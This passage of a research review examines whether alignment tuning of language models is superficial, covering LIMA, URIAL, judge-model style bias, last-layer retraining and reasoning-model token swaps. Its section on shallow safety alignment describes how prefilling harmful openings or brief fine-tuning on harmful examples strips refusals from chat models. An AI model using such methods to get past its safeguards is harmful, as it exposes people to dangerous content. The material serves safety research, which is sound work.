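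Adding 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training data had a more striking effect. The original 1,000 examples were all single exchanges, and the model trained on them failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. The researchers then tuned the base model again from the start with the dialogues included, and held ten more conversations from the same prompts. The new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Turns within a conversation aren't independent, but a fall in failures from 36% to 2% is hard to attribute to luck.

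In preliminary tests, the model was unreliable when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. After an even smaller addition to the tuning data, six examples with various formatting requirements, it could write a marketing plan under the user's headings, although the data contained no marketing plans. Zhou and colleagues tried only a few such prompts, but the result comes close to directly demonstrating the weak formulation, in which a model learns a format from very few examples and fills it with material that they did not contain.

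### From few examples to prior ability

Zhou and colleagues infer from these results that the model already had the ability before tuning, since so few examples could hardly have created it. This argument is convincing for factual knowledge. LIMA's tuning set had about 750,000 tokens, while LLaMA 65B was pretrained on 1.4 trillion, nearly two million for each tuning token. LIMA's answers about how to cook shakshuka or what a visit to ancient Egypt would be like draw on far more information than 1,000 examples on scattered subjects could have supplied.

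Skills are different, because 30 dialogues might be enough to teach a short procedure, such as checking the previous turn whenever the user writes "it". The inference therefore also depends on the examples being too few to teach the skill in question.

One can test the premise by looking at the model before it sees the examples, and the dialogue experiment partly does this. Before training on the 30 dialogues, LIMA already handled 27 of 42 turns acceptably and referred back to earlier parts of the conversation. That is better evidence of prior ability than the improvement that followed, although Zhou and colleagues put more weight on the improvement. However, LIMA had already been tuned on 1,000 examples, and the crowd workers did not compare untuned LLaMA with the other systems. Other researchers later prompted base models without any tuning.

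The inference also assumes that a preference for LIMA's reply reflects the ability people mean when they say LIMA can compete with GPT-4. If judges mostly respond to style, the experiment shows that a model can learn a good style from 1,000 examples. That would be a result about the weak formulation, and it would not show whether the model had any skill at maths or programming, or where such skill came from.

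### The missing benchmarks

*MetaAI* mainly criticizes the lack of benchmark tests for LIMA. It points out that users care whether a chatbot's code works or whether it could pass a law exam, and calls it odd to run human comparisons, the most expensive kind of evaluation, and nothing cheaper. The post makes a similar complaint about safety. Zhou and colleagues judged 80% of LIMA's replies to 30 sensitive prompts safe, but they didn't give the same prompts to the rival models, so there is nothing to compare the 80% with.

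The post's author goes further and counts the lack of reported results as evidence that the small-data corollary is false, alongside the argument that light tuning can't rule out harmful replies. Unreported tests are weak evidence at best, since researchers may leave out benchmarks because the scores were bad or because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

Some commenters thought so. One said that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, since nobody knows how much leaked or badly written test questions distort the scores. The same commenter noted that GPT-4 was the best model available, which made it very hard to beat. Another objected that two of the benchmarks the post had named, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (common-sense inference), measure capabilities, which alignment tuning was unlikely to improve. The post's author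 agreed and said they were only examples of using the standard test for whatever one wants to measure.

That last objection helps the critic more than it seems to. If tuning teaches only format, LIMA should have scored about as well on MMLU as untuned LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues missed a chance to confirm their hypothesis by leaving out benchmarks, since an unchanged score together with a high preference rate would have supported the weak formulation much better than the preference rate alone.

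Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, ran the missing tests a few months later on two other base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. They tuned one copy of each on LIMA's data and another on a much larger instruction set that included many benchmark-like tasks. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-tuned 30B model to the one tuned on all 56,200 examples of the larger set in 60.7% of comparisons. On a suite of 34 benchmarks, LIMA's data raised the model's scores above those of its untuned base, but the larger set raised them more, especially in reading comprehension.

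A random 1,000 examples from the larger set did as well on the benchmarks as all 56,200, so 1,000 examples were not too few, except for the 7B model, which needed 5,000. But GPT-4 chose the LIMA-tuned model over the resulting one 79.5% of the time, more often than it had chosen it over the model trained on the full set. The small-data corollary therefore held up better on benchmarks than the LessWrong critic expected, provided that the examples resembled the test. The kind of example mattered more than the number, and the examples that raised benchmark scores were different from those that led to the answers GPT-4 preferred. When Jha and colleagues combined 1,000 of each kind, the 30B model came close to the best result on both measures.

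In the replies examined, the LIMA-tuned models wrote longer answers and tended to use bullet points, which suggests that GPT-4 was responding to length and formatting.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

The clearest early case of judges rewarding style appeared in the same month as *LIMA*. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on conversations between people and ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and the researchers write that the quality initially surprised them.

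On benchmarks of exam questions, factual recall and programming, however, the imitation models did no better than their untuned base models, and sometimes worse. The 13B model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The tuning had changed the models' style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the most heavily tuned version 81%, nearly as often as a second sample from ChatGPT (83%). The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, about a reinforcement learning algorithm, the imitation model used the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its answer was completely wrong.

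Benchmarks can reward format too. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a chat-tuned model may lose points for a reply that contains the right name. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data clashes with the tests. When they tuned the 13B model on 6,000 short trivia questions with ChatGPT's answers, its score rose to 27. That gain may come partly from new knowledge and partly from a habit of answering briefly. But answer format can't explain the lack of improvement across all the benchmarks, since some are multiple-choice.

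Gudibande and colleagues agree with LIMA that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities, and they describe tuning as a light way to get at them. Their results therefore weaken LIMA's evidence but support much of its conclusion. The crowd workers also noticed some differences in ability, since their ratings rose with the size of the base model but barely changed as the researchers added more imitation data.

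*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, June 2023) found the same mismatch across a dozen tuning datasets. LLaMA 13B scored 14.5% on grade-school maths before tuning. After tuning on Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, it scored 15.0%, but GPT-4 preferred its replies to DaVinci003's 58% of the time. After tuning on worked solutions, it scored 40.0% but won only 6% of comparisons. Win rates correlated strongly with the number of different tokens in a model's replies.

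Raghavendra and colleagues compared preference and accuracy in 2024. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems, then gave both the same maths test. GPT-4o judged the replies, following the judging instructions from LIMA.

| Test | Model tuned on | Accuracy | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | LIMA's examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
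| Grade-school maths | Maths problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | LIMA's examples | 21% | 20% |
| Multi-step questions | Multi-step questions | 36% | 57% |

If the judge saw the same answers that the researchers marked, it chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least one maths problem in six. The maths-tuned model was right and the LIMA-tuned model wrong on at least 32% of the problems, yet the LIMA-tuned model failed to win on fewer than 16%. Part of the reason may be the format of the maths-tuned replies, which are a string of sub-questions and sub-answers followed by a bare result, unlike a chat assistant's usual reply.

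On multi-step factual questions, though, the judge favoured the more accurate model by a wide margin. Raghavendra and colleagues say little about this second result, but together with the first it shows that the model with the higher win rate can be either more or less accurate, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

### How much style counts

These studies compare whole models, which differ in many ways. To isolate what affects a judge's verdict, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, edited the replies of a single model. Reversing one important fact in each reply lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the replies lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is a little unfair, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the factual error only one. But when judge models graded style, correctness,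 completeness, conciseness and safety separately and also gave an overall verdict, the verdict correlated more strongly with the style grade (0.999) than with the correctness grade (0.88).

Newer judge models still have the bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullets. An unbiased judge would call a tie. Soumik subtracts the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for markdown, so 0 means no bias and 1 means markdown always wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.40, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10. The models showed almost no bias towards whichever answer came first, an older worry about judges, with none scoring above 0.04.

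Choosing the tidier of two equally good answers is a mild fault, and it doesn't show that these models would pick a tidy wrong answer over a plain right one. All five preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one at least 88% of the time. Layout is only one of the things that sway judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for several more, including a preference for answers with citations, correct or not, and a preference for confident over hedged wording. Gudibande and colleagues had already named a confident tone as one reason crowd workers liked the ChatGPT imitations.

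The problem may shrink as judges improve. *WorldPM* (2025) studied reward models of the kind used in preference training and corrected their scores for measurable differences in style. Larger models, and those trained on more data, relied less on style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied how models favour their own replies when judging. Rewriting the replies in another style reduced this bias, from 8.4% to 5.9% for one small Qwen model, but did not remove it, so the content must have mattered too.

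LIMA's main results came from human judges, who may be less swayed by formatting than models are. In a small check by Soumik, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a similar gap for flattery, which judge models favoured in about 75–85% of cases and people in about half. So bullet points alone probably don't explain why crowd workers liked LIMA. A fluent, confident tone might, since it worked well on the crowd workers who rated the ChatGPT imitations. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their crowd workers nearly as often as the workers agreed with each other (78% against 82%), but a shared preference for the same style would also produce that agreement.

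This evidence supports the weak formulation as a claim about chat, because it means that the quality judges reward, and developers in 2023 were tuning for, is largely a matter of style. The best support comes from the studies that measured preference and ability together. Gudibande and colleagues studied instruction tuning on conversations, and Feuer and colleagues studied preference training on Llama 3 8B. In Feuer and colleagues' clearest case, preference training raised a model's win rate with the judge from 18% to 41%. Its score for world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8, while its score for following instructions rose by about 2 points and its safety score by 5. Most of the gain in win rate therefore came from something other than knowledge.

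Win rates are a poor measure of skill. A model tuned on 1,000 maths problems solved three times as many problems as one tuned on LIMA's data, but won only 0.24% of the judge's comparisons. Supporters of the strong formulation and its critics disagree about whether such a gain is a new skill or the elicitation of an old one, but the win rate did not reflect the gain at all.

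## Comparing base and tuned models token by token

Win rates are based on whole answers, so they can't show which parts came from tuning. In 2023, Lin and colleagues looked for those parts by comparing tuned models with their base models at every token of an answer.

### Where the two models disagree

The tuned model first answers a question, choosing the most probable token at each step. For each token in the reply, the researchers then give the base model the question and the part of the reply before it, and check how high the base model ranks that token. They call the position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

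Across 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The comparison covered three pairs of models: Llama 2 7B with its official chat version, the same base model with Vicuna (which had only instruction tuning), and Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version. Across these pairs, between 5% and 8% of positions were shifted, meaning the tuned model's token fell outside the base model's top three.

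Most of the shifted tokens are part of an assistant's style, such as "Thank", "Here", "However", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". In a reply about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the details of its weight and length were mostly unshifted. The two models differ most at the start of a reply. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice is on average among the base model's top five, and by the end of a long reply the base model gives it a probability close to 1.

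This supports the strong formulation for facts, because the base model would have produced the same fact at the same point. It also seems to support the weak formulation, since the changes look stylistic. However, the percentages are weaker evidence than they appear.

In this test, the base model predicts each token given the question and the tuned model's reply so far, so it never has to write a reply of its own. Without that help, base models often repeat the question or invent new ones. Once the reply begins "Thank you for asking! The", an untuned model can continue fluently to the answer. That is good evidence that the base model already had the knowledge, but some of the later agreement arises because a few shifted tokens began a reply that the base model might not have begun itself.

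Many tokens are also easy for any language model to predict. In a reply about the creators of Superman, for example, the name Siegel is split into "Sie" and "gel", and "gel" is the obvious next token after "Jerry Sie". The 77.7% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often an unrelated model of similar size ranks the same tokens first, but Lin and colleagues compared each tuned model only with its own base.

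Comparing ranks also misses differences in probability. A token can rank first in both models with a probability of 30% in one and 95% in the other, which matters a great deal if the model samples its words at random. The two models also received slightly different inputs. Llama 2's chat version received its official system prompt, which includes instructions to be respectful and safe, while the base model received only a plain heading for the query and another for the answer. Some of the shift towards safety phrases may therefore come from the system prompt rather than from tuning.

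The most serious problem is that the share of tokens that shift doesn't measure how much the answer changes. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% of positions is about 16 tokens. Fifteen of them could be greetings and linking words, and the sixteenth a digit in the final sum. The count weights them equally, though only the digit affects whether the total is correct. Sorting tokens by type doesn't solve this either, because "cannot", one of the most frequently shifted tokens, may decide whether the user gets instructions or a refusal.

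### Three examples in a prompt

If tuning mostly teaches a manner of answering, showing a base model that manner in its prompt should have much the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), a 1,011-token prompt that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three questions with example answers. One answer is a refusal to help torture a friend who stole money, one is advice to a detective on lawful interrogation, and one is a list of types of renewable energy. The longer answers open warmly, give numbered points and close with a summary.

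GPT-4 rated the replies to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT rated the safety of replies to 200 harmful ones. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to its chat version's 4.47. With URIAL, Mistral 7B scored higher than its official tuned version (4.63 against 4.44), and so did Llama 2 70B (4.74 against 4.67). When people compared 100 pairs of replies, they judged more than 70% to be ties and, in the rest, preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model.

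The style of the examples made a large difference. With plainly written examples, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. With the examples most similar to each new question, drawn from 800,000 question-and-answer pairs, it averaged 3.72, still well below its score with the three fixed, restyled examples and their instructions. Since GPT-4 rewards style as a judge, this partly shows that a prompt can produce the style GPT-4 likes. Even so, URIAL is better evidence of prior ability than LIMA, because it involves no fine-tuning and its three examples contain almost nothing that would help with a thousand unrelated questions.

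In one case, tuning seems to have removed a fact. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly named Meta, while the tuned version answered that the name had not changed. This is only one question, but the result doesn't fit the view that tuning changes only style.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

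| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, official tuned version | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first turns, URIAL again beat the tuned versions of Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, two models that Lin and colleagues had used. It lost clearly on the newer Llama models and on GPT-4. These results suggest the opposite of Lin and colleagues' conclusion that tuning matters less when the base model is strong. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-turn score rose by 0.1 with URIAL and by 1.6 with tuning, so Meta's newer tuning evidently did something that URIAL's three examples could not.

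URIAL did much worse on second turns, probably because its examples are all single exchanges. Extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, while the tuned version scored 7.73. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar improvement when they added 30 dialogues to LIMA's data.

Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from its text-generation settings. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and penalised repetition. With similar settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns, against 7.00 with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues made the sampling more random, the base model's answers got much worse, while the tuned model's scores hardly changed. The base model's most probable answer was thus often decent, and tuning made decent answers reliable. Comparing top-ranked tokens would largely miss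 this gain in reliability.

The base model does seem to take mostly style from the examples. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.94 when the prompt contained URIAL's answers without their questions, almost the same as with both. When the researchers paired each question with a random answer from the same category, such as another coding answer, the score fell to 6.24. When the answers came from other categories, so their style didn't suit the question either, it fell to 4.13, well below the score with no examples.

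First-turn scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt, although adding a fourth example chosen by testing 100 candidates raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B v0.2 on the same data gave nearly the same first-turn scores as prompting up to about 50 examples, and Llama 3.1 8B needed 2,000 or more training examples to match the best prompts. But fine-tuning on single exchanges also improved second-turn scores, whereas putting the same examples in a prompt lowered them. This suggests that models learn something more general from these examples through fine-tuning than through prompting.

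Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that URIAL consistently failed on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which often ended its reply immediately. On grade-school maths, URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's score from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat version scored 23.0%. Lin and colleagues had themselves said that maths and coding might still need tuning. So prompting can come close to the chat tuning of 2023 on a single, ordinary question, but it falls well short on maths and longer conversations, and when compared with more heavily tuned models.

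### Retraining only the last layer

To isolate the superficial part of tuning, Chen and colleagues retrained only the final layer of the base model. A language model's earlier layers combine information from different words into a list of numbers, $h_t$, at each position $t$ in the text. The final layer, the matrix $W$, converts $h_t$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. The researchers retrained this layer by adding a trainable correction, $\Delta W$, to $W$.

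They trained the correction to make the base model's probabilities match those of the tuned model on the same text. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, summed over all positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \sum_v P^{\text{tuned}}_t(v)\,\log\frac{P^{\text{tuned}}_t(v)}{P^{\text{base}+\Delta W}_t(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it is largest where the tuned model gives a high probability to a token that the corrected base model gives a low one. Chen and colleagues trained the correction to match the tuned model's probabilities, instead of training it on new written answers, so that it could contain only what tuning had added. They used about 3,100 questions on maths, toxicity, harmful requests and truthfulness, and tested the corrected model on other questions of the same kinds.

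On the Llama 2 models, the new final layer recovered all of the safety and toxicity gains. The rate of the most harmful replies fell to zero, as it does with full tuning, from 66% for the 7B model and 80% for the 13B model. For maths, the new layer recovered an average of 58% of the gain on the Llama 2 models, but a much smaller share on Mistral and Qwen.

| Base model | Maths score, untuned | With new final layer | Fully tuned | Share of gain recovered |
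|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem about a bakery. Toula buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model ignores the quantities, adds the three prices and answers $203. The tuned model works out $204, $160 and $330 on numbered lines and adds them correctly to $694. With the new final layer, the base model also begins "To find the total cost", gets all three subtotals right and closes with a "Therefore" sentence, but it gives the wrong total, $894.

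Given the tuned model's correct solution, the base model predicts a different token in only a few places. One is that digit, where it predicts 8 instead of 6. Most of the others are words such as "To", "find" and "There", so counting shifted tokens would make the change look almost entirely stylistic.

The recovered part isn't only style, though. Before the change, the base model didn't multiply anything, and afterwards it did three multiplications correctly.

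"Superficial" here means shallow rather than small, because the final layer can use only the numbers at the current position and can't go back to combine information from earlier words. In Llama 2 7B, that layer has 4,096 weights for each of 32,000 tokens, or about 131 million in total, which is 2% of the model. A correction of that size can store a great deal, and it isn't obviously a small change by the program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues.

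That restriction makes the recovered part good evidence for the strong formulation. If changing the last layer can bring out a correct step, the earlier layers of the base model must already compute most of what the step needs. The part that the layer failed to recover shows that tuning changed something deeper than the choice of words, which counts against the weak formulation, at least for maths. But the test can't show whether that deeper change added a new skill or elicited an old one.

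A further experiment supports the idea that much of the recovered part is a general manner of answering. Chen and colleagues trained a different correction on the 7B pair of models, using only the base model's scores for its most likely tokens as input. When they applied it to the 13B base model, that model's maths score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. Because the correction works on another model, it probably contains little that depends on the first model's knowledge.

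### Whether safety behaviour is shallow

The new final layer matched the tuned model best in roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, where refusals usually begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) had shown that these tokens strongly affect whether a model refuses. Its tests used 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B's chat version opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its reply was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma 7B, the same opening lowered the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

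Conversely, when the researchers started the chat models' replies with a few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. Six steps of retraining on 100 harmful examples raised the rate for Llama 2 7B's chat version from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer, so the model isn't trained to stop midway. In preference training, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so it isn't penalized for how it would continue one. Huang and colleagues' 2026 theory adds a mathematical reason. The effect of changing one token choice on the overall rate of good replies depends on how often the model reaches that point. Every reply has a first token,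 but few share any particular run of fifty tokens, so a change near the start affects far more replies.

These results fit the weak formulation well, since the base model could already continue a refusal and tuning mainly supplied the opening. However, the researchers supplied the openings by hand, and only for harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model can identify which requests to refuse. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. Their new final layer takes only the base model's internal state as input, and it led the model to refuse harmful requests while still working through maths problems. This suggests that the base model already represented the difference between the two.

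Developers can also train safety behaviour that isn't shallow. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The tuned model then differed from the base at later tokens too, and often resisted attacks better. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still called the safety training of current models "known to be shallow", but its method trains a model to assess the request before answering or refusing. The model's token probabilities differ from those of a version without the safety training throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and then converge. The change is still concentrated, but in the assessment of the request rather than in a stock apology.

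*SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) compares a trained reasoning model with its base model. On safety prompts, their token probabilities differ strongly throughout the response, while on general prompts they hardly differ. This is evidence that safety training can change more than the opening of a response. It doesn't prove that the trained model judges requests more deeply, because KL divergence would also rise if the model only worded its reasoning differently.

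Comparing outputs can also miss a change. Huang and colleagues found that after later fine-tuning had weakened a model's safety behaviour, further safety training restored that behaviour faster than the original training had created it. The earlier training had left a trace that was barely visible in the model's replies. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (June 2026) concludes from studies of models' internal circuits that some refusal behaviour may be a separable module, but that this doesn't show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter". The shallow refusals of 2023 and 2024 are therefore better evidence about how developers trained those models than about what safety training can teach.

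### The same comparison on reasoning models

Stylistic and meaningful tokens are harder to tell apart in reasoning models. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking test to two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on maths. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted words of logic such as "But" and "So", while supervised tuning shifted many kinds of token, including many unrelated to the task. Lin and colleagues would have called "But" stylistic because it is a linking word in a chat reply, but in a chain of thought it may mark the point where the model detects a mistake.

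*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) tested how much such tokens matter. The researchers, at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. At each position in a trained model's solutions, they measured how much its probabilities differed from the base model's. The probabilities had barely changed at more than 98% of positions with a training method called SimpleRL, and at more than 83% with DAPO, a less restrictive method. As in chat models, the differences were largest on average near the start of a reply, but individual solutions had large differences scattered throughout.

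This training should look superficial too, by the reasoning that made chat tuning look superficial in 2023. The researchers therefore swapped tokens between the models on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school math competition. They let the base model write a solution, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. Then they reversed the models' roles.

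| Model that writes | Model that chooses at the disputed positions | Tokens changed per solution | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 26% | about 8% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | about 8% |

Changing 7.8% of the tokens was enough to raise the base model from solving 8% of the problems to solving 44%, which was all of DAPO's improvement. Changing one token in ten was enough to remove that improvement. Lin and colleagues found the same average share of shifted tokens, although the two studies measured difference in different ways. A small share of changed tokens therefore can't establish that a change is superficial.

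Readers also can't tell how important a token is by looking at it. The base model's substitutes were mostly sensible, and a human reader would often treat the two choices as interchangeable, yet the substitutions changed how the solution proceeded. Numerals and operators made up most of the positions that changed least, while the positions that changed most included common function words and words used in reasoning. The effect grew gradually as the researchers swapped more tokens, so it didn't come from one decisive word at the start.

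These results count against the weak formulation if "alignment" includes reinforcement learning, because a fivefold rise in solved problems is not a change of format. They are easier to reconcile with the strong formulation. Even at the positions where the models differed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. The Qwen team concludes that training steers the model towards lines of reasoning the base model could already reach. The swapping experiment alone doesn't prove this, because the trained model picked the token at every difficult point, and the base model might rarely make all those choices by itself.

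## Benchmark scores and new facts as tuning data grows

If alignment tuning teaches a model only a format, its scores should stop rising once it has learned that format. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this in 2024 by tuning base models on increasing numbers of examples and marking the models' answers right or wrong. In a separate experiment, they tuned models on news that was more recent than the models' pretraining data, to test whether tuning can add facts.

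### Scores on four tasks

The tasks were grade-school maths, programming, following detailed instructions and answering multi-step factual questions. One multi-step question was which government post the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* later held. The model must identify Shirley Temple and then recall that she was Chief of Protocol. The researchers tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Llama models of up to 70 billion. The training sets ranged from 100 examples up to 2,700 for multi-step questions, 7,500 for maths, 10,000 for programming and 15,000 for one of the two instruction datasets. Every model went through its training set three times.

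Scores rose with the number of examples on every task, roughly along a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

$P$ is the percentage of correct answers and $D$ is the number of examples. The researchers fitted the constants $a$ and $b$ separately for each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on maths, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives $19.47 \times 1000^{1/7.66} \approx 48\%$, close to the 46.5% that the model scored. It gives about 36% for 100 examples and 62% for all 7,500. Doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.09.

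The formula describes only the range that the researchers tested. It implies a score of zero without any tuning and a score above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples.

A power law can also be nearly flat. For the same model on programming, $b$ is 23.43, so going from 100 examples to 10,000 raises the fitted score only from 33% to 40%, which is not far from what the small-data corollary predicts. The gain also depends on the kind of data. On the instruction-following test, ten times as much data raises Llama 3 8B's fitted score by 21% if the training examples contain detailed constraints like those in the test, but by only 12% with plainer examples.

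In Raghavendra and colleagues' fits, each further example adds less than the one before, because $1/b$ is always below 1. The fits therefore don't support their claim that larger models improve at an increasing rate as the data grows. Larger models do gain more points from the same data. Between 100 and 1,000 maths examples, the fitted score rises by 15 points for Llama 3 70B and by 13 for the 8B model. Models that started ahead stayed ahead, so tuning didn't make up for weaker pretraining in these experiments.

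The maths problems come from GSM8K, a public benchmark that the models might have seen in pretraining. Scores rose in much the same way when the researchers repeated the test on GSM1k, a newer private set of similar problems, so leaked answers probably don't explain the trend.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what the model learned from the extra examples, the researchers collected wrong answers from Llama 3 before tuning and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o checked each one for format and reasoning errors, and for arithmetic errors in maths. Answers had to follow the sub-question format of the training data. Format errors levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

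The study's best evidence against the weak formulation is that Llama 3 8B's maths score keeps rising well beyond 100 examples, although the model has already learned the format by then. The later examples must have taught it something other than the format.

Raghavendra and colleagues also cite correlations, which are much weaker evidence. In maths, the 8B model's total number of mistakes correlated with reasoning errors with an $r^2$ of 0.98 and with format errors with an $r^2$ of 0.93. There were only four versions of the model and all the counts fell, so any two counts would correlate strongly, and the gap between 0.98 and 0.93 means little. The total would also have to follow the number of reasoning errors if nearly every wrong answer contains a faulty step. The gap is wider for multi-step questions (0.99 against 0.83), but that test has only 100 questions.

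The labels may also be biased. The instructions to GPT-4o described the maths answer as "incorrect" in the question about reasoning errors, but not in the question about format errors. This wording may have made GPT-4o more likely to find fault with the reasoning.

Even if the labels are accurate, a fall in reasoning errors can mean either that tuning taught the model new skills or that it made existing skills more reliable. Suppose a model's score on 100 problems rises from 36% to 62%. The model may have always solved the same 36 problems and then learned to solve 26 that it could never solve before. Or tuning may have raised its chance of solving each problem from 36% to 62%. The average score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires sampling many answers to each problem from the base model.

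Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both explanations, writing that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". In a later online summary, Raghavendra adds that many capabilities are hidden in a base model and hard to use, which makes it difficult to tell whether the model had already learned one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject late saturation as a test of whether a capability is new. The maths results therefore count against the weak formulation if "alignment" includes training for a particular task, but they don't settle whether the strong one is true.

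### Strong reasoning from a thousand examples

Two experiments in early 2025 seemed to suggest the opposite. In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, on 817 maths problems with long worked solutions. They started with tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They chose solutions, written by people and by models such as DeepSeek R1, that explain each step and frequently check the results. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned the same model on 1,000 questions, mostly in maths and science, with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini.

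| Measured by | Tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | None added | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None added | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | s1's selection | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
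| Muennighoff and colleagues | Random selection | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | s1's full pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |

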